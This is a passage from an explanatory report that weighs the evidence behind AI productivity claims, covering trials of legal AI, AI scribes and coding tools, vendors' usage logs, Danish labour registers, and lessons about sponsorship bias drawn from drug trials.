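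According to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025), the findings could transform how lawyers approach complex tasks. But practising lawyers may gain less than students. One of the researchers wrote in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that correcting AI-assisted work had often been slower than doing the work directly, especially for highly skilled lawyers, though the researcher thinks newer tools are changing this. Because the trial tested students, it can't show whether a partner with 20 years' experience would also be faster. The programmers in METR's study were much closer to that partner in experience.

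### Trials of AI scribes

Hospitals can measure time more easily than law firms, because their record systems log how long a doctor spends in each note. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that used these logs to study 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles. For two months from November 2024, a third of the doctors had Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third had a rival scribe called Nabla, and a third wrote notes as usual.

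At UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, 66 clinicians tested an AI scribe from Abridge over 24 weeks. All of them eventually got the scribe, but they were randomly assigned to start in week 1, 7 or 13, so those still waiting served as the comparison group. Afshar and Baumann (2026) reported the results in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*. No scribe company funded the trial.

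| Scribe and trial | Time spent on notes, compared with no scribe | Strain, compared with no scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Nabla, UCLA | 9.5% less (interval 1.8% to 17.2% less) | Work exhaustion 0.23 lower on a scale of 0 to 4 (0.46 lower to 0.01 higher) |
| DAX Copilot, UCLA | 1.7% less (9.4% less to 5.9% more) | Work exhaustion 0.32 lower (0.08 to 0.55 lower) |
| Abridge, UW Health | About 20 minutes less per eight-hour day (15 to 26 minutes less) | Burnout score about 20% lower |

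UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* gives the times behind the first row. Doctors with Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a saving of 41 seconds. Doctors without a scribe also got faster, by 18 seconds, perhaps because of the season or because they knew researchers were timing them. That leaves a saving of 23 seconds due to Nabla, whereas a before-and-after study without a control group would have attributed all 41 seconds to it.

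Many studies of AI scribes have no control group. For example, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The scribe may have caused some of that fall, but the study can't separate its effect from whatever else changed during the month.

The UCLA trial also tested the product behind Microsoft's claim of five minutes saved per encounter. The doctors without a scribe spent only a little over four minutes on each note, so they could not have saved five minutes on writing it. The comparison isn't perfectly fair to Microsoft, because the clinicians in its survey may write longer notes or have counted other paperwork, and the UCLA doctors used DAX Copilot in only a third of visits, but the trial averaged over all visits. Even if the true saving was at the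 favourable end of the interval, 9.4%, and all of it came from visits with the scribe, DAX Copilot would have saved a little over a minute in each of those visits.

Simulations can exaggerate savings in a similar way. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, clinicians who used scribes in mock consultations spent 69% less time on documentation. In a real clinic, doctors don't use the scribe for every patient, and they have to check notes about people they are treating. Even in the simulation, total consultation time did not fall significantly.

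The Wisconsin trial found a larger saving than UCLA's, perhaps because its clinicians used their scribe more, with the median clinician using it for 71% of notes. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the scribe also cut work outside normal hours by 30 minutes. Afshar and Baumann found that some extreme values came from the way they had converted the logs to a standard working day. When they left out the top 3% of observations, the after-hours saving fell to about 11 minutes, and its interval reached zero. The saving on notes held up in a similar check. It is also close to the 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours that *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports from a non-randomized study of 8,581 clinicians.

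In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 clinicians use two AI scribes in turn, in random order. One scribe saved about three more minutes a day than the other, and the clinicians preferred it. After-hours work did not differ meaningfully between the two. Because every clinician had a scribe, the trial can help a hospital choose between these products but doesn't show how much time either saves compared with having no scribe.

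Together, the trials support a modest saving that depends on the product and on how often doctors use it. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that combined studies of different designs, estimated the average saving at about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is a small effect, its interval included zero, and the reviewers had low certainty in the result.

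The evidence that AI scribes reduce strain is weaker than it first appears. In the UCLA trial, DAX Copilot users reported less exhaustion even though they saved no significant time. The benefit may come from being able to look at the patient instead of the screen, and clinicians interviewed after the Wisconsin trial described this kind of change. But both trials measured strain with questionnaires, and the doctors knew whether they had a scribe. Those who had wanted one and been refused may have reported more strain as a result, a bias that randomisation doesn't remove. The UCLA researchers said that their findings on strain needed confirmation in larger trials. Doctors in their trial also reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies.

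### What the trials can support and what they miss

A trial can justify an advertised time saving if it tested the product on sale, with users and tasks like the buyer's, and counted all the time the work took. GitHub's trial meets that standard for small, self-contained exercises, but it doesn't show that Copilot makes software teams twice as productive. The UCLA trial supports a claim that Nabla saves doctors some time on notes, but the best estimate is seconds per note.

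In most of the trials on office work, experience seems to affect how much the tools help. Copilot helped newer programmers more, and in the GPT-4 trial the quality of the weakest students' work improved most, while METR's experienced developers lost time. A vendor that tests its tool on beginners and sells it to specialists could therefore overstate the benefit without misreporting anything. Newer tools may reduce this difference, but nobody has shown that they remove it.

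Some of the time a user saves may also become work for somebody else. A trial that times a junior lawyer only until they hand in a memo leaves out the time a partner spends checking it. METR included the time programmers spent responding to reviews but not the reviewers' own time. Firms that ask only the tool's users about savings will miss this work too.

Most trials are also short, and the tool can change while they are running. Afshar and Baumann point out that Abridge's software might not work the same way in week 15 as in week 2, and that hospitals get no notice of updates. Publication also takes months or years. Cui and colleagues published their analysis in 2025, but they studied Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when it completed lines of code and programmers did not yet have agents that could finish whole tasks. Drug researchers have spent longer studying whether company-run trials, like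 the Copilot trials, tend to find larger effects.

Finally, trials become harder to run as tools improve. METR is considering several ways around this. It could pay more for shorter, stricter experiments, but these would show little about long-term use. It could set fixed tasks, as GitHub did, but these would be less realistic. It could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop people holding back particular tasks but probably put off even more volunteers. An employer can more easily randomize the order in which staff get a new tool, as UW Health did. Once the last group gets the tool, though, there is nobody left to compare with, and the company has to rely on its records.

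## Records of tools in ordinary use

Many organisations hold data on AI tools without having run an experiment. Software companies log who submitted each piece of code and when, vendors log requests so they can bill for them, and some governments keep registers of pay and working hours. These records can cover thousands of people over several years, all doing their own jobs with their usual pay and deadlines. Researchers can sometimes also use the records to find out what happened after a user finished a task, such as whether a colleague checked the code, the company released it or anyone downloaded it.

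People in these records chose for themselves when to start using a tool and how much to use it. Researchers often deal with this by using difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose a programmer completes 20 pull requests a month before adopting AI and 30 afterwards, while colleagues who don't use it go from 20 to 24 over the same months. The programmer's output rose by 50%, but the colleagues' rose by 20% without AI, so the estimated gain from AI is only 25% (1.5/1.2). That is correct if the programmer's output would otherwise have grown as fast as the colleagues' did. If the programmer took up AI just as a busy project began, the estimate will be too high.

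### A company that ordered its programmers to double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer, meaning those that colleagues had accepted into the project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data on condition of anonymity and took no part in the analysis.

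Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The increase was slightly larger among developers who worked at the company in both periods, so the company did not reach its target by hiring faster people. But the order to meet that target could also explain the increase, because programmers who know that their employer is counting pull requests have a reason to split up their work or submit trivial changes.

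The researchers found little sign of this. Output rose by only about 10% after the order, and each developer's output rose further once they started using AI. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. Features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

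The evidence on size is weaker than it looks, because AI tends to write more code for the same job. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote 47% more lines with AI and still took longer. A programmer using AI could therefore split one task into two pull requests of normal length. The evidence on timing is better, because the comparison group included developers who were under the same order but never used AI.

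How much of the doubling AI caused depends on the comparison.

| Comparison | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|
| All active developers, early 2025 and April 2026 | 109% |
| Each developer with their own past, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 72% |
| The same, but also with colleagues in the same month | 46% |
| Average effect of adopting AI over the whole period, compared only with developers who had not yet adopted it | 14% or 18%, depending on the method |

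He and colleagues take 46% as their main estimate. Much of the remaining increase came to everyone at once in early 2026. AI may have caused that too, for instance through better models or automatic code review, so they put the effect on the company between 1.5 and 2.09 times. The figures in the last row could be due to chance. They probably understate the gain, because they average over months when people were still learning and don't count the early 2026 jump as an effect of AI. Few developers were left for comparison by then, and only 36 were working without AI after the last model release in the study.

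A vendor could pick a far more flattering number from the same data. Output roughly tripled among the quarter of adopters who used AI most, while light users gained nothing. But people with a lot of code to write will use a coding tool more, so heavy use may be a result of high output as well as a cause.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, which is some reassurance about quality, but a company undoes a change only after someone notices a fault, and people at this company were checking changes less closely. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. Software reviewed 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%. He and colleagues see no sudden drop in quality, but they note that their measures miss defects, service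 failures and code that is hard to maintain.

The tools also cost more as use grew. Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. That excludes other tools and the reviewers' time.

Few customers will match these conditions, since the company put no limit on spending and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The difference fits METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down on large, mature projects. He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

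### How gains shrink between writing and release

Suppose a team writes ten changes a week and its reviewers can check up to twelve. If an AI tool doubles the writing to twenty, the team can release only twelve, so its output rises by 20% and its review queue grows by eight changes a week. A programmer on the team can then correctly say that AI has doubled their speed, while a manager correctly reports a 20% gain. The company in the previous study kept its queue down mainly by handing reviews to software.

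The same limit applies to one person who does every step. On a personal website, Dubach puts writing code at 25% to 35% of software development. If the share is 30%, a tool that wrote all the code instantly would still leave 70% of the work to do.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this shrinkage among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records of their work and, for GitHub Copilot, confidential usage data from Microsoft. They distinguished three generations of tool: autocomplete, like the early GitHub Copilot; agents that work under a developer's supervision; and agents that work alone and return a finished pull request. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

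| Stage of the work | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the same tools as raising coding activity by 180%, measured in commits, or releases by 30%. Releases are closer to what a customer wants to buy.

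Both percentages are averages of individual changes, so they are probably higher than the rise in total output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. The estimated gains were larger for less active developers. The release figure covers a minority of developers, because the researchers had to leave out anyone with no release in the weeks before adoption.

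Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They avoided current non-users because some of them may be using AI without leaving a public trace. The estimated effect of AI could therefore include other changes between the two years. To check, they applied the method to two coding tools that don't involve AI and found very small effects.

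Their explanation for the shrinkage is a formula for how much of a gain passes from one step to the next. If output at one step rises by a factor *A* and human effort at the next step stays the same, output at the next step rises by a factor of

[*θA*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* is how strongly the next step depends on the earlier one. If it is 0.5, 1% more code gives about 0.5% more finished changes. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. The researchers estimate *σ* at 0.25, so *ρ* is −3. With *θ* at 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next step by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If *σ* were 1 or more, output would have no such limit.

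The formula's main weakness as a forecast is that it holds human effort fixed. People who save time on writing can spend it on reviewing, and better agents may need less review. Demirer told MIT Sloan that companies should look for places where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help there.

Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, and measured how much people used them. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of these, sharply in Apple's and Chrome's. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, has not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps have almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies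 write for their own use or sell to other businesses, which accounts for much professional programming.

### Pay and hours in Danish registers

If AI saves a lot of working time, some of the benefit might appear in people's hours or pay. Researchers can look for this in Denmark by linking survey answers to official records of both. In 2025 Humlum and Vestergaard did so in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, using two surveys from late 2023 and 2024. The surveys covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect, including accounting and software development.

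Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, or some 13 minutes of a Danish working day, which is half of what British officials reported for Copilot. The economists used difference-in-differences to look for effects on recorded hours and earnings and found none in any occupation. According to FlowingData (2025), their confidence intervals excluded average effects larger than 1%.

The revised version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), again finds no effect on pay or hours two years after the launch of ChatGPT. It rules out effects larger than 2%, a looser limit than the earlier version stated. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect among heavy users, early adopters or the workers who reported the largest gains. The last result is particularly useful for judging surveys, because workers who said AI saved them a lot of time did not earn more or work fewer recorded hours as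 a result.

The result doesn't prove those people wrong. They may have filled the saved time with other work, and the economists did find new tasks, such as checking what AI had written. Employers or clients may have kept the benefit, and pay often adjusts slowly. Official records of hours may also miss a salaried employee who goes home early. The registers are therefore weak evidence against a claim that a tool saves 13 minutes a day, but much stronger evidence against a claim that chatbots had noticeably raised these workers' pay by late 2024.

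The work itself did change. Humlum and Vestergaard report that people who adopted AI moved into better-paid occupations, though too few did so to affect average earnings. Humlum told RFBerlin that anyone who looks only at headline figures for jobs and pay "will miss the transformation already underway". The study predates the widespread use of agents, so it can't show how current tools affect pay.

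US payroll data suggest a larger change in who has a job. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. These figures measure jobs rather than time saved, and other causes, such as a general hiring slowdown in those occupations, could account for part of the fall. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence on current effects inconclusive.

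### Vendors' own usage logs

Vendors have the largest records, since every request to an AI tool passes through their computers. These logs are excellent evidence of how often people use a tool and for what. To calculate time saved, however, a vendor has to estimate how long the same work would have taken without the tool, which the logs don't record.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations from the company's own chat service would take with and without Claude's help. Claude estimated that the average task would take a person about 90 minutes alone and that its help cut the time by about 80%. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says* reported the company's extrapolation that such gains could add up to 1.8% a year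 to American labour productivity growth over the next decade.

Both times are guesses by the vendor's own product, and the work continues after the conversation ends. If the user spends another 27 minutes checking and correcting the answer, the task takes 45 minutes and the saving drops from 80% to 50%. If the answer is useless, there is no saving. Anthropic partly accounted for failure in a follow-up in January 2026. The Decoder reported that Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks of under an hour that came in through Anthropic's interface for software developers, and at about 45% of tasks of over five hours. The estimate of the productivity gain fell by half. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lower figure, but the size of the drop shows how much the first one depended on assuming that Claude succeeded.

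Outsiders could check such an estimate by running a randomised trial on a sample of the tasks and timing people until the work was good enough to use. The times could show whether the model's guesses are too high or too low for each kind of task. Privacy would make it hard to share real conversations, but users could volunteer theirs or researchers could write similar tasks.

OpenAI has published several studies of Codex, its agent for coding and other office work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, report that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens a month in June 2026 as in November 2025. Tokens are the fragments of words in which models write, so the figure measures how much text the models produced. OpenAI's legal staff surely did not do 13 times as much legal work. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two as paid contractors.

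OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, comes closer to measuring results. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of delegated research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without human help rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

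OpenAI described its method in an earlier report with the same main title, from September. An AI classifier examines each session and judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI sorts the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. The charts leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November figure also leaves them out, it could be far from the true success rate. Suppose 100 tasks include 30 uncertain ones and 32 clear successes. The published rate would be 46% (32 of 70), but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

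Researchers have also changed the kinds of task they hand over, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) noted, so better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise. The effect can be large, because agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. In a mix of just these two kinds of job, if monitoring grew from a fifth to half, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

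An agent that completes 46% of tasks does not save 46% of the time, because someone has to instruct it and check its work. If a researcher spends half an hour doing this on a three-hour task, and has to start again alone whenever the agent fails, the average time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. Some failed attempts will be useful starting points, which would raise the saving, but others will contain mistakes that take longer to find, which would lower it.

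The tools are also expensive at this level of use. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $50,000 a month. That is nearly 60 times what the company with the order to double output paid per developer for Claude Code in April. OpenAI's researchers don't pay list prices, but a customer who hopes for similar results has to weigh that cost against the time saved.

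OpenAI could make its success rate easier to trust by having people judge a random sample of sessions without knowing the classifier's verdicts, and by publishing the share of uncertain outcomes. To separate the effect of better agents from that of better delegation, it could run each new model on the same fixed set of tasks. An experiment can also compare models, as METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) did by randomly assigning people to an older or a newer model for the same task.

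Anthropic has let an outsider, METR, check some of its figures. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, where leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this estimate. In its own assessment, published in November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI pointed out that METR had no control group and that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

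## Sponsorship bias in drug trials and signs of it in studies of AI tools

Much of the evidence about AI tools comes from companies that sell them. Microsoft and GitHub staff helped run GitHub Copilot's first trial, OpenAI's own software judges whether OpenAI's agents succeed, and vendors could withdraw from the Vals AI reports after seeing their scores. There are probably still too few studies of AI tools to show how much this distorts the overall evidence. Medical researchers have far more studies to compare, because drug companies have paid for trials for decades and other funders have often tested the same drugs.

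### Company-funded and independent drug trials

In 2017 Lundh and colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. The review combines 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

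The company-funded studies were more likely to find that the treatment worked, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies would. The ratio compares the shares of favourable studies, so it doesn't mean that the drugs looked 27% more effective.

Company-funded studies also reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as independent ones, and their conclusions agreed with their own results 0.83 times as often (interval 0.70 to 0.98). If conclusions matched results in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of every 100 company-funded ones. A doctor who reads only the conclusion of a company-funded paper is therefore more likely to be misled.

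Careless methods don't seem to explain the bias in company-funded drug trials. Reviewers usually check trials for standard faults, such as letting doctors guess which group the next patient will join, or losing track of patients. Company-funded trials did about as well as others on these checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which drug). Lundh and colleagues concluded that company funding introduces a bias that the standard checks can't explain. A vendor's test of an AI tool can likewise look careful and still favour the vendor.

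An innocent explanation may be that companies mostly pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to believe in. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) controlled for this by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

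Across all the antidepressants and antipsychotics in the data, a drug's measured advantage was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was involved, an increase of about half over the base of 0.35. The chance that a drug would be the most effective in its trial rose from 39% to 67%. Oostrom also found that companies tend to test better drugs and choose weaker competitors for them, so a simple comparison of company-funded and independent trials mixes the effects of those choices with bias.

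### Unpublished trials

Most of the effect Oostrom measured came from trials that were never published in a journal. Outsiders know about these trials because a company that wants to sell a new drug must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its plans for each mid-stage and late-stage trial in advance, and then the results, good or bad.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner's group, compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what journals had published. The files covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

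| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Journal article agreed with the FDA | Journal article gave a positive impression instead | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have counted 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. The FDA counted 38 out of 74, or 51%. When the researchers combined the trials, the drugs' effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Much of the distortion came from unpublished trials, so most of the articles about positive trials could have been accurate. The researchers couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit articles or the journals had rejected them.

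Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update with the same main title, looked at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Fifteen were negative, and seven of those (47%) were published in journals as negative trials, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the update's slightly different count. Six of the other eight were never published. The company behind the remaining two combined them in a single article with a favourable result, using a different method of handling patients who had dropped out. Published results still exaggerated the newer drugs' effect, but by half as much as before (0.05 standard deviations instead of 0.10), and the exaggeration disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

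The abandoned Copilot trial at Accenture could have gone unreported in the same way. If Cui and colleagues had left it out of their appendix, nobody outside the companies would have known about it.

### Weak competitors

A company can also publish everything and still choose a competitor that is easy to beat. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined trials that compared one newer antipsychotic with another. Two doctors read the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials with the drugs' names and doses hidden, and judged which drug each abstract favoured. In 27 of them it was the sponsor's drug, so different companies' trials contradicted each other.

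Heres and colleagues then looked for design choices that might have favored the sponsors' drugs. By the mid-1990s, several studies had suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses brought more side effects without more benefit. Some later trials by risperidone's competitors still allowed up to 12 milligrams. Trials against olanzapine often capped it at 15 milligrams a day, which ruled out the most effective dose of 20. Short trials also put a drug that doctors must introduce gradually at a disadvantage against one they can start at full strength. The researchers called their analysis speculative because they couldn't prove that any of these choices had changed a result.

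*A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants. Olanzapine did better than both risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone did better than quetiapine. The pooled evidence was therefore consistent with two of the three sponsors' claims in the title of Heres's paper, but not with the claim that quetiapine beats olanzapine. A sponsored result can be right, but a reader can't tell from one trial whether it is.

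Thomson Reuters made a similar choice when it compared its model, which could search Westlaw, with models that could search only the web. An AI vendor can also handicap a competitor's model by giving it poor instructions or a low computing limit, much as a drug trial can give a competing drug at the wrong dose.

### Switched outcomes

Most trials measure several things. Researchers are supposed to name one or two in advance as primary outcomes and judge the treatment by those. If a useless drug has a one-in-40 chance of looking significantly better than a placebo on each measure, and a trial has 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one favours the drug is 1 − 0.975<sup>20</sup>, or about 40%. A company that can choose its main outcome after seeing the data will therefore often have something good to report.

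Documents from lawsuits showed how this worked with gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that Pfizer sold as Neurontin. Researchers obtained the internal plans for 21 trials of the drug against other conditions, including migraine and bipolar disorder. According to NEJM Clinician, journals had published 12 of the trials, and in eight of those articles the primary outcomes differed from the plan. According to The Pharma Letter's *Pfizer disputes NEJM findings of skewing data on Neurontin*, eight published trials reported a significant benefit, five of them with a changed primary outcome. The plans named 21 primary outcomes for the published trials, but the articles left out six and demoted four to secondary outcomes. Twelve of the 28 primary outcomes in the articles were new. ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated* reported that Pfizer denied trying to mislead doctors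 and pointed out that the research grew out of a report written for the litigation.

The problem extends beyond drug companies. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, whoever had paid for it. It compared each article with the trial's plan or public registry entry and found unexplained differences in 58 of 67. On average, an article added more than five outcomes without saying they were new. The researchers sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

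Missing trials and switched outcomes can together hide most negative results. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* compared FDA records of 105 antidepressant trials with the journal articles about them. The FDA had judged 52 of the trials negative or questionable. Journals published 25 of those, but ten appeared as positive because outcomes had been dropped or swapped. Another five had abstracts that claimed the treatment worked. Only ten of the 77 published trials were therefore plainly reported as negative.

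Studies of AI tools can measure many outcomes, which lets vendors choose which ones to report. A vendor with the data from METR's first trial and no preregistered plan could have advertised that developers produced more code with AI and left out that they took longer.

### Registering trials in advance

Registering a trial in a public database in advance should prevent both problems, because others can then notice if the trial disappears or its primary outcome changes.

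The best-known evidence for registering trials comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

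Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If researchers could have chosen the outcome after the trial, they could have claimed success in almost half of the trials, close to the rate before 2000.

Other things changed around 2000 besides registration, so the study can't prove that registration caused the fall. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out some other explanations. The later trials were no less likely to use a placebo, and 23 of the 25 had company money or free drugs, so a decline in company support can't explain the fall. But another possible reason is that there were fewer good new heart drugs to test.

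Oostrom's results support registration, since the advantage of company-funded drugs was smaller after leading journals began to require it in 2005. But *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were just as likely as unregistered ones to favour the new drug. *Preregistration in practice* found that preregistered psychology studies had larger samples than others, but no fewer positive results and no smaller effects. Goldacre and colleagues' work suggests one reason: a registered plan does little good unless somebody compares it with the published article, which took their team between one and seven hours per trial. Regulators don't always enforce reporting rules either. Turner and colleagues noted that the US government had left more than $5 billion in fines for unreported trials uncollected.

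Among the studies of AI tools, the Stanford audit was preregistered, but the Copilot trials at the three companies were not.

### Studies that found little difference

Company funding isn't always associated with larger measured effects. Nineteen papers in the Cochrane review compared effect sizes, but Lundh and colleagues couldn't combine them because the papers reported their data in different ways and their findings varied. For surgery, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies. Five found a link between company funding and positive results, and six did not.

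*Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* examined cardiovascular trials and found a ratio of 1.01 between the effects in trials with and without company involvement, which is almost no difference. But only 12% of the trials had no company funding, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

*Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* compared 25 company-funded analyses, each combining many trials, with 25 similar analyses that had other funding. All of the company-funded analyses reached favourable conclusions, compared with 80% of the others, but in the 18 pairs that reported comparable figures, the effects did not differ by an important amount. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal studies of statins,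 which are cholesterol drugs. The independent studies found larger benefits, but the company-funded ones were more likely to draw favourable conclusions (95% versus 75%).

In these studies, company funding affects how results are described more consistently than it affects the results themselves. vLex's announcement about Vincent AI likewise described the hallucination results more favourably than the researchers had. Buyers who can get the full results are better off reading those instead of the vendor's summary.

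### Vendor and outside figures for the same AI tool

A counterpart to the Cochrane review would sort many AI studies by who paid for them and compare the results. The two surveys of radiology products sorted papers this way but only counted them, so they don't show whether the independent papers reported worse performance.

It can also be hard to tell whether a study is independent. *Head-to-head comparison of commercial artificial intelligence solutions* tested products that look for blocked brain arteries, using patients at a stroke centre. A reader might class it as independent because of the setting, but one of its authors co-founded the medical AI company Avicenna.AI and owned stock in it, and another had also owned stock. The authors disclosed this, and it doesn't make their results wrong, but it would matter in any comparison of vendor-linked and independent work.

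For a few tools, a vendor and an outsider have both published figures.

| Tool | Vendor's figure | Outside figure | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | About 90% accurate | 42% accurate | Questions and grading |
| CoCounsel, summarising | Passed 90.6% of tests | Met 77.2% of marking points | Documents and marking |
| Epic Sepsis Model, first version | AUC 0.76 to 0.83 | AUC 0.63 | Definition and timing of sepsis |
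| Epic Sepsis Model, second version | AUC 0.83 to 0.86 | AUC 0.82 to 0.92 | Hospitals |
| DAX Copilot | Five minutes saved per encounter | 1.7% less time on notes, possibly no saving | Survey answers or computer logs |
| Workado's detector of AI-written text | 98% accurate | 53% accurate | Academic or general text |

The vendor's figure is higher for five of the six tools. This looks like sponsorship bias, but the sample is tiny and not random, since several of the tools became well known because the figures disagreed. For each of the five, the two tests also differed in more than who the testers worked for, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the vendor's interest in the result.

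Vendors often reply that independent evaluators tested an old version. Products do improve, and the reply is easy to check if the vendor gives a figure for the new version, since an independent retest should come close to that figure. A retest did come close to Epic's figure, but LexisNexis gave no figure for its second generation of Lexis+ AI.

Different tasks could also explain why vendor and independent results differ. GitHub and METR gave their programmers such different work that their opposite results may have nothing to do with who ran the trials. For Westlaw, however, leaving out the audit's least realistic questions narrows the 48-point gap by only three points.

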